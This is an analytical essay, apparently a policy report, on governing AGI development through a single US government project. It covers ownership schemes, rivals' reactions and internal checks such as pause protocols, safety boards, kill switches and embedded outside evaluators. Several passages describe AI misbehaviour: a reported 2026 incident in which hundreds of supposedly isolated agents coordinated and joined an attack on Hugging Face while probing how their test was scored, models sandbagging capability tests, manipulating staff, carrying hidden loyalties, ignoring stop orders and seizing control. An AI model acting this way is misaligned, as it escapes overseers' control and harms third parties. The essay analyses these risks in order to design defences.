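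Aschenbrenner could reply that the comparison does not matter because a government project is inevitable and would be better started early. Hadshar and Davidson agree that an early start would be better if the project were inevitable, but they do not think it is. Training costs may force small developers out, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make money. The government could also protect its interests through defence contracts. If one company began to pull far ahead, officials could require it to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power.

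Forethought thinks the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects. In one of its hybrid designs, a central project would do only pre-training and safety testing. It would then share near-frontier models with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers.

### Regulation, open ownership and wide use

Regulation could centralise approval while leaving development to companies. Forethought suggests that companies could be required to get a central body's permission before training a significantly more capable model. This would resemble nuclear licensing. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, a separate regulator would have no project of its own to protect.

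The main objection to relying on regulation is that it may be too slow. Aschenbrenner expects AI to automate AI research and compress years of progress into months, too fast for officials to write and revise safety standards. Bostrom shares this worry and compares the situation to a military campaign, which commanders cannot run by issuing regulations. But a licensing body does not need a detailed rule for every danger, because it can refuse any step that the developer has not shown to be safe, as the FDA does with vaccines. It would have more difficulty making good decisions within days, and would need enough technical staff to avoid relying on the developer's own judgement.

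Bostrom proposes an open global investment model, in which people and governments around the world could buy shares in one or more AGI companies, most likely American ones. The US government could still regulate these companies or halt their work, but it would promise not to nationalise them. Foreign investors would share the profits and have some influence, so their governments might have less reason to race or resort to sabotage.

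Bostrom supports the claim of wider ownership with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans, about 4.2% of the world's population, shared control of a national project equally and everyone else had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates the coefficient for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is still extremely unequal but less so.

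This comparison is of little use for judging control if some shares carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's illustration, ordinary shares have one vote each and special shares, some of which might go to founders, have 1,000 each. If one share in a hundred were special, the holders of special shares would have 1,000 of every 1,099 votes, or 91%. Bostrom wants both profits and votes to be widely held, but his model does not guarantee it.

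Foreign investors would also have to believe American promises. The June 2026 order made this harder by showing that Washington could cut off every foreign user of a model within hours. Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad, or giving a group of countries keys that could jointly disable the hardware if the United States broke its promises. Those measures would reassure investors, but they would also give an American government more reason to object to open ownership. Open ownership could apply to one company or several, and Bostrom takes no position on how many a country should have.

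In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) accept that a large national programme may be necessary, but want it to be public and civilian-led, like Apollo. It would help schools, small businesses and hospitals use AI. They argue that a country gains more from applying a general-purpose technology widely than from inventing it first. The programme would also fund technical approaches that companies neglect, in case the current one fails, which is also the reason for pursuing parallel development paths.

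Chessen and Martell blame nuclear power's loss of public trust partly on its association with weapons, and expect a secret AGI project to create the same suspicion. The history of the Atomic Energy Commission supports their point about secrecy, though the commission did some of the damage to public trust by withholding evidence about civilian reactors. Apollo is a less reassuring model than they suggest, because it was also a race against a rival power and had no independent check on safety before the fire that killed three astronauts.

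### How rivals might respond

Barnett and Scher expect a national project to alarm other countries, which might see it as an attempt to build a decisive weapon. China could respond with a crash programme of its own or threaten to sabotage the American one. Barnett and Scher therefore rate the risk of war as high under a national project and medium under the present approach.

Everyone Harris and Harris consulted about this agreed that the United States could not hide the project, because its electricity use would reveal it. Harris and Harris nevertheless want the project to include, from the start, operations to delay China's AI work. They admit that this risks escalation, but argue that China would also steal from or sabotage a private company that came close to superintelligence.

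That may be true, but a project that attacked Chinese laboratories would give China another reason to retaliate. China has not visibly merged its own developers, and an American project meant to match a centralised Chinese one might encourage China to do so.

Barnett and Scher also think a national project could help stop the race. With all domestic development in one place, the government would have fewer developers to coordinate if it wanted to slow down. If the project's leaders decided that their work was too dangerous, they could switch to building the technology needed to enforce a halt. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Fear of a German bomb was a major reason for starting it, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

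### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

Fewer outside experts would make honest mistakes, as well as misconduct, harder to find. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face partly tests this argument, because it shows who noticed when a developer lost control of its AI agents.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, on 20 July the company found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. That was nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

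Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies how to control AI), then helped to establish what had happened, and published their findings on 26 August alongside OpenAI's. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how their test was scored, not to steal the answers. Other developers could learn from this that monitoring each agent separately might miss a problem involving hundreds of them.

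If a secret government project had caused the same breach, Hugging Face would probably still have noticed the intrusion. But the project could have hidden its role, and officials could have classified the records investigators needed. Hugging Face might never have learned who attacked it, and other developers might not have found out that their agents could do the same thing.

A well-isolated project should have fewer breaches of this kind. But if a failure stayed inside the project, there would be no outside victim to report it. The uranium hazard at Oak Ridge was discovered because Segrè happened to visit from another site.

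The breach does not show that a country needs several competing developers, because neither Hugging Face nor METR was a rival laboratory. Amazon's discovery of the Fable 5 jailbreak is better evidence for that, since Amazon develops AI models itself. METR relies on companies for access, so private development does not guarantee outside investigation either. A government project could admit investigators and let them publish, but only by giving up some of the secrecy its supporters consider essential.

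### Forecasts that events have tested

Aschenbrenner expected AI to bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, took in $89 billion from data centres in the three months to 26 July 2026, Fortune reported. Aschenbrenner also expected Washington to become seriously alarmed around 2026 or 2027, and the June order suggests that some officials did. His central prediction, a government project by 2028 at the latest, could still come true. So far officials have relied on export law and voluntary agreements, and the companies remain separate.

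In April 2025, Harris and Harris reported that researchers at the leading laboratories believed AI was less than a year from automating most software engineering. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. But Help Net Security reported in September that OpenAI's agents needed human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. The researchers' forecast was nearly right about writing code but probably too early for the rest of software engineering.

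The cost estimates went out of date faster. Harris and Harris cited a forecast that the large cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion that year and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. Matching the 2026 figure would take more than 40% of that budget, so a government project would depend even more on private money than Harris and Harris expected.

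Harris and Harris also wrote that no national security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China on superintelligence seriously. Axios reported that in September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents, along with a wider dialogue on AI. Discussing incidents is much easier than verifying limits on development, but it is more cooperation than the professionals Harris and Harris spoke to thought realistic. An American project that sabotaged Chinese laboratories would put that cooperation at risk.

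## Proposed checks inside a single government AGI project

If the United States built AGI in a single government project, somebody would need the power to catch its managers' mistakes and stop their abuses. Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed design for this. She takes no position on whether to centralise AGI development, but proposes seven safety features in case the government does. She developed them partly from semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She does not say how many people she interviewed or where they disagreed, so readers cannot tell from her paper how widely experts support any one feature.

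### Getting bad news to the top

One check Hastings-Woodhouse proposes is information escalation. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at fixed intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities. This is meant to prevent the kind of failure that preceded the Challenger launch, when engineers knew of a danger but the officials who approved the launch did not.

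They would also report each time "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, grew by a set factor. When she wrote, OpenAI's rules used a factor of two, Anthropic's four and Google DeepMind's six. Over a 64-fold increase, those rules would trigger six, three and two reports respectively.

She would adapt CRITIC for emergencies. American agencies have used this system since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the President and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Under the 1979 rules, any official could write a warning, but only the National Security Agency could transmit it. An AGI project that copied this arrangement would let one office delay a message, as Groves delayed Szilard's petition.

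Staff who disagreed with their managers would have a formal dissent channel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has such a channel. A panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the complaint, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse would let a surrogate argue the case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous.

Fear of retaliation has often kept people from using such channels, and the law may not protect them. Contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" have legal protection, but few people could prove that an untested AI model posed one. She suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

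### Stopping a run and restarting it

Under the pause protocols, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by going to a designated contact. Senior staff would take turns in this role and would not interact with the model while on duty, in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked for the halt might have an hour to justify it to the audit and risk-monitoring teams. If the warning was credible, the board and a senior official would hear of it within several more hours.

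The President could also order a halt, but the data centre would have no outside network connection, so the order would go through the same contact. The whole stopping system therefore depends on one person, who might be unreachable, deceived or part of a plot. Adding a second contact would be an easy way to fix this.

The right to stop work also gives a saboteur a way to slow the project. Requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour limits the damage. Hastings-Woodhouse considers allowing staff only to request a pause, but a request might take too long if a model were escaping.

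The technical teams would have to make a safety case before they could start pre-training, post-training, or internal use, or give the model access to more systems or data. This would put the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the booster would fail.

Safety cases currently work better for reactors than for AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, and nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. A model may also recognise a test for dangerous capabilities and deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging. The board could then approve a dangerous model because its test results made it look safe.

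Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. Its leaders would be under pressure to accept a weaker case instead, especially if they thought China was close behind.

### Who would judge the safety case

The board that votes on safety cases would get its authority from Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes selecting its members much as the government selects those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. That board has up to five members, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate. No more than three may belong to one party, and the law requires expertise in nuclear safety. Unlike the nuclear board, the proposed board could issue binding decisions. A simple majority could change reporting rules, but putting a new model into internal use or restarting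 training after a pause would take a supermajority.

The board is meant to catch risks that the builders have underestimated or decided to tolerate. It would be hard to staff, because many qualified people would already work for the project and ordinary machine-learning credentials are a poor guide to who is qualified. In a survey of 111 AI experts that she cites, most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk.

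Its authority would cover technical safety but not how the government uses the technology. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the boundary is blurred, because fear of a rival could affect how much risk members accept.

The audit feature gives the board two sources of advice. An internal audit team would check whether staff followed the safety rules and whether those rules worked. The Pentagon's inspector general could do some of this, and its reports to Congress already become public within 60 days, except for classified material. But that office probably lacks the technical skill, so she suggests a special inspector general, like the one Congress created for Afghan reconstruction. Presidents can dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025, so this auditor would be most at risk of dismissal when investigating the White House.

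A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each checkpoint. In 1983 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, warned that officials who both measure a risk and decide whether to accept it may distort the measurement. It did not recommend separating the staff completely, because the two groups might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate them but have them meet regularly, perhaps weekly. The bigger weakness is that nobody has a proven way to estimate these risks, and a board might trust a reported figure such as 2% far more than the team that produced it does.

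### Rivals and automated research

Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the project less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes a geopolitics division to track China's progress separately from the teams building AGI, who might exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. She suggests housing the division in the Defense Department, though the department might have its own reasons to exaggerate.

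The division would also write detailed plans for a pause, a threat of war, a Chinese breakthrough, the theft of model weights and an attempted coup from inside the project. In a lasting pause, the United States would tell China that it had stopped and, ideally, show it why. The coup plan might call for shutdowns or military intervention, but the plan would be of little use if the people who had to order these steps were among the plotters.

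A verification project, perhaps at one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying a treaty that limited AI. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a forbidden training run leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from a permitted one. Chips might be designed not to run without a licence, or not to join large clusters. One proposal that Hastings-Woodhouse cites estimates that a concerted effort could produce convincing prototypes of programmable controls in about 18 months, while a RAND study estimates that such mechanisms will take several years to develop and deploy. The verification project would keep leaders from concluding that they had to continue because no agreement with China could work, though it would not find faults in a model.

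Her last feature is a plan for automated research, under which the board would limit how much authority AI systems could have and how much they could accelerate the work. If AI made development 30 times faster, she argues, human reviewers might have to work at least 30 times as many hours to keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes a similar idea among five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

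Enforcing a speed limit requires measuring the speed, and a team could hide an acceleration by crediting AI's work to its human staff. The project might also save time by using AI to review AI, but if the reviewer and the researcher were copies of the same model, they would probably overlook the same flaws.

### Coups that need few people

Hastings-Woodhouse's paper sets aside most of the danger of concentrated power. Davidson and Hadshar, who published a comparison of one project with several in 2024, examined that danger with their colleague Lukas Finnveden in 2025. They argue that leaders who tried to seize power have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and that any of these people could refuse or warn others. A leader whose staff were AI systems would need the cooperation of far fewer people.

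Suppose a plot needs 20 people and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing in a way that stops it. The chance that the plot goes ahead is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If obedient AI does 15 of the jobs, only five people can refuse, and the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or 59%. Training the AI to refuse would help, but 15 copies of one model would probably all refuse or all obey, so together they would offer about as much protection as one person.

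Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The head of a government or company could openly replace staff with AI that obeys only that leader. Someone inside a project could secretly train a model to serve them, and that model could pass on its loyalty when it helps build its successor. Or a small group could keep the best systems to itself, which would give it better military planning and cyberattack tools than anyone who might resist.

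Under the proposed checks, developers and governments would adopt rules against AI helping with a coup and train models to follow them. Auditors would search models for hidden loyalties. Several independent groups would have access to the most powerful capabilities, and the project would disclose what its models can do and how it uses its computing power.

Each remedy has a drawback. Whoever controls training can remove a rule unless others must approve the change. A model that refused anything resembling a coup might also refuse to help a lawful government put one down. Insiders who built a hidden loyalty into a model would know how the auditors look for it. Wider access gives thieves more targets, so a security chief and an official worried about coups could reasonably want opposite policies.

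The argument applies less while armed forces and police still depend on people, because software cannot physically occupy a parliament. But someone could build secret loyalties into a model years before anyone used them, so a project would need the audits well before its AI could replace soldiers. Plotters would also have to give AI systems great power with little human oversight, which could help a misaligned AI seize control for itself.

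### Votes, keys and ownership

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, an unfinished proposal for a coalition of countries, includes some of these remedies as concrete rules. Votes follow ownership shares. The United States would have 52%, the eight other founding countries would share 15%, and other participants could hold the remaining 33%. Ordinary decisions need a majority, which the United States has alone, while major ones, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, need two-thirds.

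The summary of the proposal also requires two-thirds of the founding countries to agree to a major decision, but the draft treaty omits this rule. Under the treaty, the United States could get the extra 15 points it needs from countries outside the founding group, without any of its eight founding partners. If the two-thirds rule applied, it would need five of them to agree.

A national project could use the same structure. The President's appointees would hold a majority on ordinary business, but major decisions would also require separate consent from the members chosen by each party in Congress. A two-thirds vote alone would offer little protection if the President's allies filled most of the seats.

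Forethought also treats setting limits on the AI's values as a major decision. One of these limits would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single person or country. In a national project, this would stop a director from quietly changing whom the model obeys.

Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. An American version might give switches to several institutions, so that one captured office could not keep a dangerous model running. But any holder could shut the project down for a bad reason. Forethought suggests a milder version in which each country could destroy only its own share of the chips.

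The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders. One method could split a secret into five parts so that any three recover it but two reveal nothing. This protects stored copies from a thief or a disloyal official. But the weights have to be available for the model to run, so someone who controlled the running system would not need the parts.

Companies could build the AGI under contract, but the project would own the models. Private investors could share the profits without voting rights, which avoids the problem of founders' shares in Bostrom's scheme. The arrangement would be temporary, and members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A national charter with an expiry date would make leaders seek consent again, provided they still needed Congress's money or permission by then.

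### Outside evaluators inside a laboratory

Private developers have begun to test one check that a government project could copy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. He compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff, and committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for its competitors.

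Company reports cannot replace an embedded evaluator, who could look at what the company left out. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require deletions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the deletions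 were justified.

These terms followed a dispute in which, Reuters reported, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits on access.

Anthropic also requires evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of it, although it chose its own evaluator. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six evaluators cannot share their work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

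Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that the company would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described this as a promise.

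The size of the team limits what it can check. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell said that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. If AI made the laboratory's research 30 times faster, keeping the present ratio of evaluators to research would take 180 evaluators. Six people can still find serious faults if they choose what to examine and the company cannot predict their choices.

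METR also lacks a bank supervisor's power to give orders; it can only review and publish. The Decoder reported that in June Amodei had called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency able to block or withdraw dangerous models. In a secret government project, METR might not even be able to publish, since officials could classify its findings. A law could let evaluators take classified reports directly to a committee of Congress, but such a committee can become a project's advocate, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did.

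OpenAI's September proposal for safety documentation during frontier training would go further than observation. It resembles Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoint before post-training but does not specify who could reject the document. The reviews in the company's November rules appear not to cover the start of a run. No developer has publicly given an outsider the power to refuse a training run.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects to Amodei's view that careful operation and moderate caution can make the risks very small. If nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, the system could escape even if an evaluator confirmed that the staff followed every rule. The evaluator would be more useful with the authority to report that the rules themselves were inadequate.

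### An illustrative allocation

The following arrangement combines the proposals above to govern one large reinforcement-learning run in a government project. It is an illustration, not a published plan.

| Power | Who holds it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | A five-member safety board, with four votes needed | It judges safety and cannot order the project to start a run |
| Review | The project's risk-monitoring team and embedded outside evaluators | Each team tests the model itself and reports to the board before seeing the other's findings |
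| Stop | Any engineer, evaluator or auditor, or the President, through either of two duty officers | Only the board can restart the run, unless both review teams agree within an hour that the alarm was false |
| Appeal | A three-member panel appointed by Congress | It can return a decision to the board with reasons but cannot approve a run |

The project director could appeal against a refusal, and any engineer or evaluator could appeal against an approval. The run would stay stopped for up to a week while the panel decided. The panel would have no power to approve a run, because with parallel approval the director would need only one of two bodies to agree.

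If the director hides an alarming test result, the evaluators can find it because they have the original records. If a duty officer ignores a warning, the engineer can go to the other duty officer. If one board member approves everything, a run still needs the agreement of three of the other four, and if one refuses everything, the others can approve a run without that member. A President who wants to hurry can replace the director but cannot restart a stopped run. A mistaken halt lasts an hour if both review teams recognise the mistake, and longer if they don't.

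A second team gives much less protection when both teams make the same errors. If each team independently misses 20% of dangerous runs, both miss 4%. But suppose that in one dangerous run out of ten, the model hides its abilities from every test the teams use. Both teams then miss all of those runs and 4% of the rest, or 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 13.6%. Hiring a third team to run the same tests could not bring the figure below 10%. A third team might do so if it studied the model's internal workings or watched how the model behaved when it had no sign that it was being tested.

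The board would add little protection in those cases, because all five members would be reading two reassuring reports. All five might also believe a false estimate that China was three months from AGI and accept risks they would otherwise refuse. If the engineers, evaluators and board members used the same AI model to summarise the training records, one flaw in that model could mislead everyone in the table.

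The arrangement also works only if people obey it. A President whose party controlled Congress could fill the board and the appeal panel with loyalists over several years, and no single appointment would look like a coup. If AI agents ran the data centre, they might ignore a duty officer's order to stop. The project would need a manual power cut-off and guards who would let the officer reach it.
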